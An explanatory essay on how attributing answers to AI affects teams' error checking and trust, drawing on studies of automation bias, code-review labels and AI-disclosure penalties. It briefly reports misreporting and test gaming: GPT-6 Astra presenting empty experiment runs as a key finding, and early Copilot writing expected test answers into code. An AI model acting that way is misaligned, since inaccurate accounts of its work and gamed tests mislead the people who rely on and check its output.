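# How Citing AI Answers Changes Error Checking and Trust in Technical Teams

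## What happens when someone brings an AI answer to a team

An AI answer is text, code or analysis that an AI system produces and a team member or AI agent brings into the team's work. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands or editing files. Engineers, analysts and scientists now share AI answers in team chats, code reviews and meetings. Whoever shares an answer is the sender, and the colleagues who have to read, use or approve it are the recipients.

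Suppose a company's database stops responding because an update to one large table has stalled and holds a lock on it. Every program that needs the table waits with its connection open, until the database reaches its connection limit, the maximum number of programs that can connect at once. An engineer pastes the error log into ChatGPT and posts to a channel of six people, "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause." The diagnosis is wrong, but it looks sound because the log shows errors about too many connections. Raising the limit would only let more programs connect and wait for the same table.

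Anyone with access could discover this in a minute or two by listing the open connections and seeing what each one is waiting for. That would be a check because it could show the claim to be wrong, as could running a test, opening a cited source or redoing a calculation. Reading the message and finding it plausible is a much weaker check, because a wrong message can also be plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of a program's parts). Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One explained, "When I am rushing, I am more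 mindless." An outage makes the problem worse because people have little time to check, even though the high stakes give them more reason to.

### Four ways of bringing in an AI answer

Because the engineer quoted the answer and attributed it to ChatGPT, colleagues know where the diagnosis came from, but not whether the engineer looked at anything else. The engineer might use "ChatGPT says" to warn them that nobody has checked the answer yet, or to persuade them by citing a source that is usually right.

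The engineer could also have pasted the answer, "The connection limit is the cause," without saying it came from an AI. Colleagues would then take it for the engineer's own diagnosis and base their trust in it on the engineer's experience.

The engineer could also have checked the answer before adopting it as their own. In this outage, a check would have stopped them from sending the message, because the list of connections shows the lock. If an AI answer passes the check, the sender can vouch for it and explain why. But to recipients, a checked answer may look exactly like one pasted without an AI label. They can tell the two apart only if the sender describes the check.

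Finally, an agent could have submitted the answer directly, with no human sender. In software teams, it would usually do this by opening a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can inspect before someone merges it into the common version. Here the agent might propose a one-line change that raises the connection limit. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change, perhaps runs it, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it. The reviewer may be the first human to look at an agent's change, whereas a person who opens a pull request has normally looked at the change already.

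A provenance label tells readers whether a person or an AI system produced a piece of work. "ChatGPT says" is an informal example. Researchers have varied such labels in experiments to see whether readers check labelled work more carefully, but a label only identifies where an answer came from, not whether anyone tested it.

### Errors, effort and trust

Automation bias is the best-studied problem with how people use a machine's advice. It means relying on the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result. A commission error is following the machine's wrong advice, as the team does if it raises the limit because of the message. The same message can also cause an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Here, nobody looks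 for a stalled update because ChatGPT's reply did not mention one.

Whole organisations can also fall into automation bias. Kahn and her co-authors give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

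In group psychology, social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone, and diffusion of responsibility is feeling less obliged to act because others could. Someone in the channel who only skims the log because they expect the others to read it too is loafing. If nobody opens the log because each of the six thinks another might, responsibility has diffused. Both can happen without an AI, but an AI answer makes them more likely because it can make the diagnosis look finished.

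Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. A team that ignores every message beginning "ChatGPT says" will never follow a wrong one, but its outages will last longer when ChatGPT has correctly identified the cause. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, including 76 it had answered wrongly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Participants worked with the AI's output directly rather than hearing it from a colleague.

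When a colleague passes on an AI answer, recipients may trust the answer (is the connection limit a likely cause?), the colleague (would this engineer post something untested?) or the team's process (will somebody look at the connections before anyone changes the limit?). They can trust one of these without trusting the others. For example, a recipient who doubts ChatGPT may leave the message unchallenged because they think highly of the engineer, and one who doubts both may do the same because a reviewer will see the change later.

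*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 knowledge workers who credited AI with expertise but still felt they had to verify its answers, at least when the content was new to them. They felt no such need with human colleagues, least of all with superiors. One said of a supervisor: "if he says it like that, then it must be that way." If those habits are common, people will probably check an AI answer less when a colleague passes it on without saying it came from AI. This is an inference, since the interviews concerned people's own use of AI and not answers forwarded by others, and the sample was small.

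### How reliable AI answers are in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI answers are correct often enough that people post them, but they still need checking. How often they are correct depends on the task.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research design. The models had about the same context a new employee would get, and a single attempt at each task without human help. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making basic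 charts, because Fable 5.1 mostly gets it right first time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

One of the October failures resembles the database outage in that the symptom was real but the explanation was wrong. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the cap on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A recipient who saw only the write-up would have taken this for a result.

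OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The gap between kinds of work is larger than either increase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for their users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

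Monitoring a training run for problems is the closest of these tasks to diagnosing an outage, and agents fell short on it about one time in five. None of these figures measures the error rate for one-line chat questions, which models surely get right more often than jobs that would take a person all morning.

The kinds of errors have also changed. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are no longer simple mistakes or hallucinations (invented facts). When asked to rebuild a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model made no major errors that Mollick could find, but it confidently interpreted the poems without considering what Auden had said about them, and it did not notice this omission. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with Epoch's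 token budget. Small mistakes still occur and can affect other work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing a set of mathematical results in October, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

A better assistant leaves colleagues fewer errors to find, but it may also make them more likely to miss each error that remains. Psychologists call this pattern the low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. In a mock baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search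 performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the items contain one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners among those affected, along with drivers, who notice road hazards less when hazards are rare.

Searchers seem to miss rare targets partly out of habit, since someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times answers faster the next time. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of trials among 60 people, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The effect is hard to remove. One series of experiments tested seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one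 that helped was occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

Searchers can miss a larger share of targets at low prevalence and still miss fewer in total. Suppose they check 1,000 bags and the miss rate at 50% prevalence is *m*. There are 500 targets, so they miss 500*m*. At 1% prevalence there are 10 targets and the miss rate is 4*m*, so they miss 40*m*. The total falls by more than 90%, even though each target is four times as likely to be missed. Searchers would have to check 12.5 times as many bags at 1% prevalence to miss as many targets as they did at 50%.

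Growth on that scale is plausible with AI answers. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, though running time is only a rough proxy for the number of answers somebody has to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a milder example in which harmful approvals still rise by half if AI triples the applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

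Baggage screening is in one respect a better model for reading a chat channel than the older laboratory work on vigilance, in which people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on, and messages in a channel stay in view too. But a wrong diagnosis should be harder to spot by reading than a knife is in an image, because it has no distinctive appearance. On the other hand, the recipient can query the database, while a screener who has only the image has no comparable check. The direction of the effect probably holds for people who check AI answers by reading them, but the fourfold figure applies only to the baggage task.

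### What kinds of evidence there are

Laboratory experiments, such as those on air crews and on people working alongside a robot, assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that a label or a second checker caused a difference. Their weakness is that the task is usually short and participants who miss an error do not have to keep working with the same colleagues afterward.

Surveys and interviews can show what people in real jobs believe and remember, but not lapses that nobody noticed. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and that discovering this "snapped me out of it". If the article had existed, the participant might not have noticed any lapse to report.

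Repository records, the stored history of a software project with its pull requests and review comments, show what reviewers did in a large number of real reviews. They show an approval and its date, but not whether the reviewer ran the code or only glanced at it, and they cannot reliably identify AI-written code that its sender left unmarked. As with OpenAI's figures, a difference between human and agent pull requests may reflect which work teams chose to give to agents.

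Classroom studies follow student groups through a shared project, sometimes for weeks, and an instructor can set every group the same problem. Students form working relationships, but they seldom have the seniority, specialised knowledge or long memory of one another's mistakes that a team of engineers has.

Few experiments vary only whether someone in a working team cites AI, so most evidence on the effect of "ChatGPT says" comes from studies of similar situations. In a direct test, equally trusted engineers would give the same wrong diagnosis to many six-person teams, adding "ChatGPT says" in front of it for half of them. Researchers would then count how many teams in each group listed the open connections before raising the connection limit.

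## Marking an answer as AI-generated: does it make people check more?

A sender first has to choose whether to tell colleagues that an answer came from AI. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif, Liang and Tahir, 2025) surveyed 111 developers and found that 76.6% always or sometimes declared AI-generated code, while 23.4% never did. Those who declared it wanted to keep track of it for later review and debugging, or felt an ethical duty to. Those who did not had often rewritten the code heavily, or thought that using AI was much like consulting documentation or a forum. Senders may also keep quiet because admitting to AI use can make colleagues trust them less.

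People who recommend labels usually expect them to work as a warning, so that somebody in the outage channel would list the open connections before changing the limit. The opposite prediction is that colleagues would trust an answer more because it came from a machine, and would accept ChatGPT's diagnosis sooner than the engineer's own hunch. Each prediction could be right for some people, so an experiment that averages over everyone might find no effect.

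Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether people check work labelled as AI-generated, because a reviewer can reject all of it without testing any. The more useful experiments also measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, or record what people did before deciding.

### Early experiments with students

Research on machine labels predates ChatGPT. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 60 small pull requests to 37 computer science students lying in a brain scanner. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each one. Each pull request came with a picture of its supposed author, either a man, a woman or a computer avatar representing an automated repair tool, which is a program that generates bug fixes. People had actually written all the pull requests, and the researchers swapped the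 pictures between two versions of the test so that the same pull request appeared under different authors.

The students accepted 78.03% of the changes under the machine label, 79.68% under a man's picture and 84.36% under a woman's. The differences among the three labels are statistically significant, but the woman's label accounts for most of them. With roughly 570 decisions per label, the gap of 1.65 percentage points between the machine and man labels could easily be chance. The students spent an average of 21.7 seconds per change under both of those labels, although the time limit left little room for extra care. Since the researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, we can't judge the quality of the checking from the lower acceptance rate.

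Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave people more time but had only ten participants, also students. Each reviewed six patches (small code fixes), with up to ten minutes per patch, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers attributed half of the patches to a repair tool and half to an invented developer, regardless of who or what had written them. The label made no detectable difference to acceptance, accuracy or time, but it did change where the students looked. They spent more effort on the code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more on the tests when they thought a machine had. They found the human-labelled patches more readable, yet rated the machine-labelled ones higher overall and were more willing to give the machine a critical task. With ten people this is little more than a hint, but it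 fits the idea that a label can change what reviewers look at without changing what they decide.

The best evidence for warning people that an answer is AI-generated comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing 12 errors made by an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the errors. The researchers told 14 of them beforehand that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its origin, and 11 of those never realised it came from an AI.

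The informed group fixed 57.7% of the errors (97 of 168), and the uninformed group fixed 44.6% (75 of 168). Informed participants also reported more effort and looked at the material for longer. They seem to have traced the code more often, using searches and jumps between definitions 4.6 times per task compared with 2.8, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Writing "ChatGPT says" in a team channel may not produce the same gain. Every participant already knew the job was to find errors, so the disclosure affected how well they searched but could not affect whether they searched. The researchers also told them about Copilot directly, while a colleague can skim past a label in a message.

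Perhaps more important, Copilot's errors at the time were peculiar. In one program it wrote the expected answers to the sample tests into the code, and in another it gave a lion feathers. Someone who knew that an AI had written the code could guess what to look for, and some participants said they would worry less about syntax and more about logic in AI code. The label gives a recipient in late 2026 less of a clue. GPT-6 Astra wrote up Epoch's empty runs as a finding, a mistake that a tired human analyst could also make.

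### Larger experiments in 2026

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates right from wrong answers. In it, 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI and whether the code was simple or complex. They also took account of whether the revision was correct, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong revision (over-reliance) or rejected a right one (under-reliance).

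The label had no statistically supported effect on either, but people accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers also found no support for the idea that the label matters more in complex code, where a struggling reader might be most tempted to defer to a machine or most in need of a warning. An experiment of this size can miss a small effect, so the result does not prove that the label has none. On this evidence, though, a team that wants fewer wrong changes to get through would do better to make each change easier to understand than to rely on a label.

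Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, reached a similar result with people who review code at work. In autumn 2025 they asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The message describing each change stated whether its author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, or on how many comments they left. They did rate identical code higher when its author had a senior title, so the experiment could detect the effect of a label.

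The number of comments is only a rough measure of checking. One comment may identify a serious bug while five complain about variable names, and Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Partway through the study, they began requiring at least one comment because some participants had left none, even on code with bugs. They also did not ask whether participants had noticed the AI label, and anyone who missed it could not have reacted to it. Some participants clearly did notice, because 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

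Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, whereas 20 of the 28 people in the Copilot experiment had never used Copilot. Familiarity may explain why the later label had so little effect, since someone who already assumes that most code has some AI in it learns little from a label saying "used AI".

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report a much larger difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered the same questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests mostly generated by AI. When rating their initial trust that the code was correct, 64.9% rated the AI-authored pull requests lower, 24.3% rated both the same and 10.9% rated the AI-authored ones higher. Asked directly, 61.1% said they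 required more evidence before approving AI-authored work.

The answers also show what kind of evidence they had in mind:

| Share of respondents who reported | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approving once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approving once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
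| Running or inspecting tests on difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewriting part of the difficult logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Asking for specific evidence when a doubt remains | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Blocking approval when a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approving and recording the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents were more likely to use tests on AI-authored code, but less willing to approve the code on the basis of those tests. These responses are consistent if the AI also wrote the tests, since a generated test can repeat the mistaken assumption in the code it checks. Respondents did not report more checking overall. They described about three methods of verifying difficult logic whether or not AI wrote the code, but for AI-authored code they favoured methods that do not rely on the author's claims. If reviewers behave as they reported, an AI label prompts the kind of check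 that could expose a wrong answer.

### Why the survey and the experiments disagree

The way the survey asked its questions probably explains part of the gap. The two versions of each question appeared on the same page, with the version about human-authored work always first. People who have just described how they treat a colleague's work will naturally wonder what they should do differently with an AI's. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, different people saw different conditions, so participants had no such comparison to prompt them.

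Respondents could also guess what the researchers expected (a demand effect), because the survey stated that it was comparing human and AI authorship, offered "stricter scrutiny" as an answer for AI-authored code, and asked what made approving that code more difficult. Careful reviewing is also part of a professional's self-image, so few people like to admit that they approve work without checking it properly. These pressures cannot explain all the results, however. Respondents who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have reported being stricter with AI-authored work on every question, but more than a quarter said they required about the same evidence for both, and missing or weak tests were almost equally common as a reason to stop reviewing human-authored (47.7%) and AI-authored work (46.9%).

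Reviewers may also misremember or not notice what they do. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the pictures of pull request authors, though only 2% reported doing so. By contrast, the students in the brain scanner attributed problems to a machine that had written none of the code. They made 23 remarks against the supposedly machine-written changes and 8 in their favour, and complained that the code was confusing or hard to read.

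The difference in task seems to me the largest part of the explanation, or at least the part that would remain even with a perfect survey. A label experiment changes only the name attached to the same code, while a survey respondent remembers or imagines a whole pull request. Among respondents who found AI-authored work harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned the AI's lack of project context, 29.7% the lack of an author who could answer for the work, and 26.6% the size and number of its changes. Reviewers could be stricter with AI-authored pull requests for these reasons and still be indifferent to the label itself.

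*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found in records of real reviews that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Such records can't establish whether reviewers checked the AI-generated code more closely or the code just needed more correction.

On this point, a chat message like "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause" is closer to the label experiments than to the survey. It is one line long, comes from a colleague who can answer questions about it, and has few of the features that make reviewers wary of a large AI-authored pull request. I therefore expect the label alone to have very little effect on how much people check in a team that uses AI every day, though no experiment described here tested a chat message.

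### Does "AI says" discourage disagreement?

Even if the label itself has little effect, its wording might matter. Gajria (2026), in *AI does not 'say.'*, objects to colleagues reporting in meetings what AI "says" about a question. Gajria, a senior clinical lecturer in primary care, argues that the verb attributes judgment and understanding to a system that predicts likely sequences of words. Describing a machine in human terms makes people see it as more competent and trust it more, even when they know it has no mind. Gajria suggests that an apparently objective answer could then suppress dissent in a group, because anyone who disagrees seems to be contradicting an authority rather than a tool. The phrase "AI says" also hides the person who chose the tool, framed the question and interpreted the answer. Gajria prefers "The model generated…" or "When prompted with…, the system output…".

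It is unclear how much effect the verb has on its own, since people also say "the log says" or "the manual says" without imagining that either has a mind. The claim about groups is also a conjecture. Gajria cites research on human-like descriptions of machines but offers no test of this phrase, and the experiments described above tested individual reviewers and did not vary the verb in their labels.

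*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) varies only the AI's stated role and the model named in an AI-use statement. But its reviewers are six AI systems filling in a conference review form, so the experiment doesn't show how engineers in a meeting would react. The paper also cites earlier work on human readers, in which the label "AI-generated" did the most harm when people took it to mean that a machine had done everything. If that holds for technical teams, senders should worry less about which verb describes the AI's role than about making clear how much of the work was the AI's and how much was their own.

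A test of Gajria's advice would need to separate the effects of two changes. "When prompted with this error log, the system output…" drops the word "says", but it also tells colleagues what the AI had to work with. If more people objected to the answer after reading it, the extra information might be the reason. A fair test would give every group the same information, use "says" with only some of them, and count how many people challenged a wrong answer. Replacing the verb in the meantime takes no extra work, but "The model generated the following diagnosis" still doesn't tell colleagues whether anyone has looked at the open connections.

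### What a useful attribution contains

The engineer in the outage could have written, "I gave ChatGPT the error log and asked why new connections fail. Its diagnosis was the connection limit. I confirmed that we have reached the limit, but I haven't looked at what the open connections are waiting for." The diagnosis is still wrong, but the message includes the question and what the sender did and didn't check, so a colleague would know to find out what the open connections are waiting for.

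The question put to the AI matters because it shows what information the AI had. ChatGPT had only the log, so it could not determine which update held the lock. Some developers already share their prompts. Kashif and colleagues found that declarations of AI use in code ranged from a simple note to the full prompt, an explanation of the code and remarks on its quality. Some evidence suggests that people use prompts when they have them. In the Copilot experiment, participants looked back and forth between the code and the comments, most of which were the prompts that had produced it, and one participant described matching the output to the input. However, both the informed and uninformed groups had those comments, so the experiment does not show that adding the question helps people find more errors.

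The evidence on the second part, what the sender checked, is about what reviewers want. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents which two items would be most useful to have at the start of a review. For human-authored pull requests, 11.7% chose a summary of what the AI had generated and what a person had edited, compared with 35.6% for AI-authored ones. The share choosing a statement by the submitter that "I can explain and maintain this change" was 16.3% for human-authored pull requests and 33.9% for AI-authored ones. Naming a maintenance owner was no more popular for AI-authored work, which suggests that reviewers want a person who understands the change, not just someone to hold responsible. A clear statement of the change's purpose and constraints was still the most common choice for AI-authored work, at 47.7%.

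"I checked it" is too vague to be much use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent's change that passes its tests, with no record of whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. The outage message has a similar problem. The engineer did check, but the check could not have exposed the error, because the database would be at its limit whether the limit or the lock was the cause. A colleague can notice this because the message names the check. A vaguer assurance could do harm by persuading others to skip the check that would have found the lock.

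The part about what the sender did not check has the least evidence behind it, and senders have a motive to leave it out. If 43.9% of reviewers do block AI-authored work when a doubt remains, admitting a gap may delay the change. In the outage, that delay would be worthwhile because the missing check is so quick. Rahman and colleagues recommend that submitters state which questions are still open, but their survey did not test whether recipients then answer them.

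They propose an experiment that would compare a bare label with a package of project-specific evidence, and measure how many defects reviewers find and how long they take. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also leaves to future work which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-authored pull requests. The candidates include records of where the code came from, logs of the checks and explanations of the reasoning. For now, the case for naming the unchecked part is practical, since it takes the sender one sentence and saves a recipient who reads it from working out which check is missing.

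## How colleagues judge the person who cites AI

An engineer who tells the outage channel "I gave ChatGPT the error log, but I haven't looked at the open connections" helps colleagues judge the diagnosis. Colleagues also learn that the engineer went to a chatbot first and posted before finishing the investigation. If they hold that against people, engineers have a reason to hide their use of AI, and the team loses information it needs to check their answers.

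### Why effort used to be visible

In the essay *It's rude to show AI output to people*, Alex Martsinovich points out that writing used to take more effort than reading, so anyone who came across a page of text could be sure that somebody had spent time on it. Martsinovich calls this an "innate proof-of-thought" in a passage reprinted by *Stop Sloppypasta*, a web page on the manners of sharing AI text. It helped busy readers decide what deserved attention, though it never proved that the text was right.

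A long, detailed message used to be a sign that its sender had investigated the problem, because it took effort to fake. Suppose half the people who post a diagnosis have investigated. Of those who have, 80% write a long message, and of those who haven't, only 10% do. A reader who sees a long message can then be 89% sure that its sender investigated (0.40 ÷ 0.45). If a chatbot lets people who haven't investigated write long messages just as often as those who have, that figure falls to 50%, the same as before the reader opened the message. These numbers are invented, but engineers who spend an hour on a problem and write it up by hand do lose out, because length no longer distinguishes their message from one a chatbot wrote in ten seconds.

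Readers also tend to rate work more highly when they believe it took more time and effort to make, a habit Kruger and colleagues named the effort heuristic in 2004. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure among freelancers, links this heuristic to AI use. People assume that AI-assisted work took less effort, so they often think it inferior whatever its actual quality, and they judge novices more harshly than established professionals. For a diagnosis, effort matters mainly as a sign that someone has run a check, but it is an unreliable sign because an engineer can spend an hour reading the log without ever listing the open connections.

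Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already studying AI-mediated communication, in which an AI writes or edits people's messages to one another. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they suspected that an AI had written the hosts' profiles, at least when they saw a mix of AI-written and human-written ones. For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text. Some could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging programs suggest. The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they found the partner.

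However, their suspicions were not very accurate, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Partners who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative, perhaps because the suggestions were so cheerful. A team that marks people down for sounding like a chatbot will therefore sometimes mark down someone who didn't use one.

### What people lose by admitting to AI use

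Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran the best-known experiments on disclosing AI use, published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. The 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output.

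In their summary of this work, Butler and colleagues report that the penalty was smaller among people who looked favourably on technology, but did not disappear. They also report that participants trusted a person who disclosed AI use less than they trusted an AI doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to uncertainty about who is responsible when a person and a machine share the work.

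Schilke and Reimann (2026) examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust in a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in the director averaged 2.38, about 15% lower than the 2.81 average among those who read the same letter without the disclosure. Those told about ChatGPT also saw the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed to the job and less authentic.

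Schilke and Reimann propose that people first find the AI use odd, which makes them wonder about the user's commitment and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink once AI use seems ordinary. The experiment can't establish that order, because they measured the three impressions without varying them separately. A dismissal letter is also a poor stand-in for an error log, because a worker who is losing a job can reasonably expect the manager's own attention, and a database problem raises no such expectation.

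Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes each one. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. The AI group expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less inclined to tell anyone which tool they had used.

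The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. In it, 1,215 people read about an employee who got help from an AI, a human coworker or nobody, and rated the one with AI help as the laziest and least competent. The result held across 384 versions of the description, which varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

The other two experiments found limits to the penalty. In one, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well the candidate they picked performed. Those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, and AI users seemed slightly better suited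 to it.

Ratings cost nothing to give, so they may exaggerate how much people care. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI use. Participants earned a bonus of up to £1 by counting emojis in five picture grids, and some of them could look up an AI's answer, which was always correct. A second group of 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy these bonuses, and each penny they spent destroyed five pence. On average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI for all five grids, which cost them about 7 pence. Some of that has nothing to do with AI, because people in such games may destroy a stranger's money for no apparent reason. But they destroyed more of the bonus when someone had used the AI for more grids. Everyone they judged had answered all five grids correctly,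 so they can't have been punishing bad work.

Counting emojis is an unusual task because there is almost nothing to reward but effort. During an outage, a correct diagnosis is worth more after ten seconds than after an hour. Engineers may resent how easily a colleague found the lock, but they still benefit from having the database back.

### Engineers judging other engineers

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. They told some that an unnamed engineer had written it with AI, and others that the engineer had written it without. Participants rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped.

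According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), participants gave the same code similar average quality scores with and without AI (7.02 and 6.90, not a statistically significant difference). But they rated its author lower when AI was used, presumably because they gave some of the credit to the AI. Ratings of women fell about twice as much as ratings of men (0.83 points against 0.41). Engineers who did not use AI themselves lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, while those who did use it barely lowered theirs. Male engineers who did not use AI were the harshest, and lowered their ratings of women by 1.79 points.

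The penalty in China was found at a large technology company where, as Butler and colleagues note, only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. The most important exception is their own experiment at Microsoft, where nearly all engineers had adopted it. The 447 engineers in the experiment rated the code and its author's competence and laziness. Disclosing AI use changed the competence rating by −0.034 on a standardised scale, and the plausible range, from −0.130 to +0.061, excludes a penalty as large as the one in China. The engineers also felt comfortable telling others that they used AI to write code (6.17 on a seven-point scale). Some engineers may have missed the AI labels, which could have hidden part of any penalty. The invented authors had no obvious gender, so the experiment couldn't test whether women still face a larger penalty.

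Familiarity with AI explains much of the difference between the two companies and fits the hiring experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ober quotes Reimann as saying that trust fell even among people who used AI often. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors and rated the doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who are unlikely to find AI strange.

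The kind of task probably matters as well. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticised the use of AI for writing code or organising schedules far less than its use for social tasks. Effort is part of what the other person wants in a social task, but colleagues don't need an engineer to have struggled over a SQL query.

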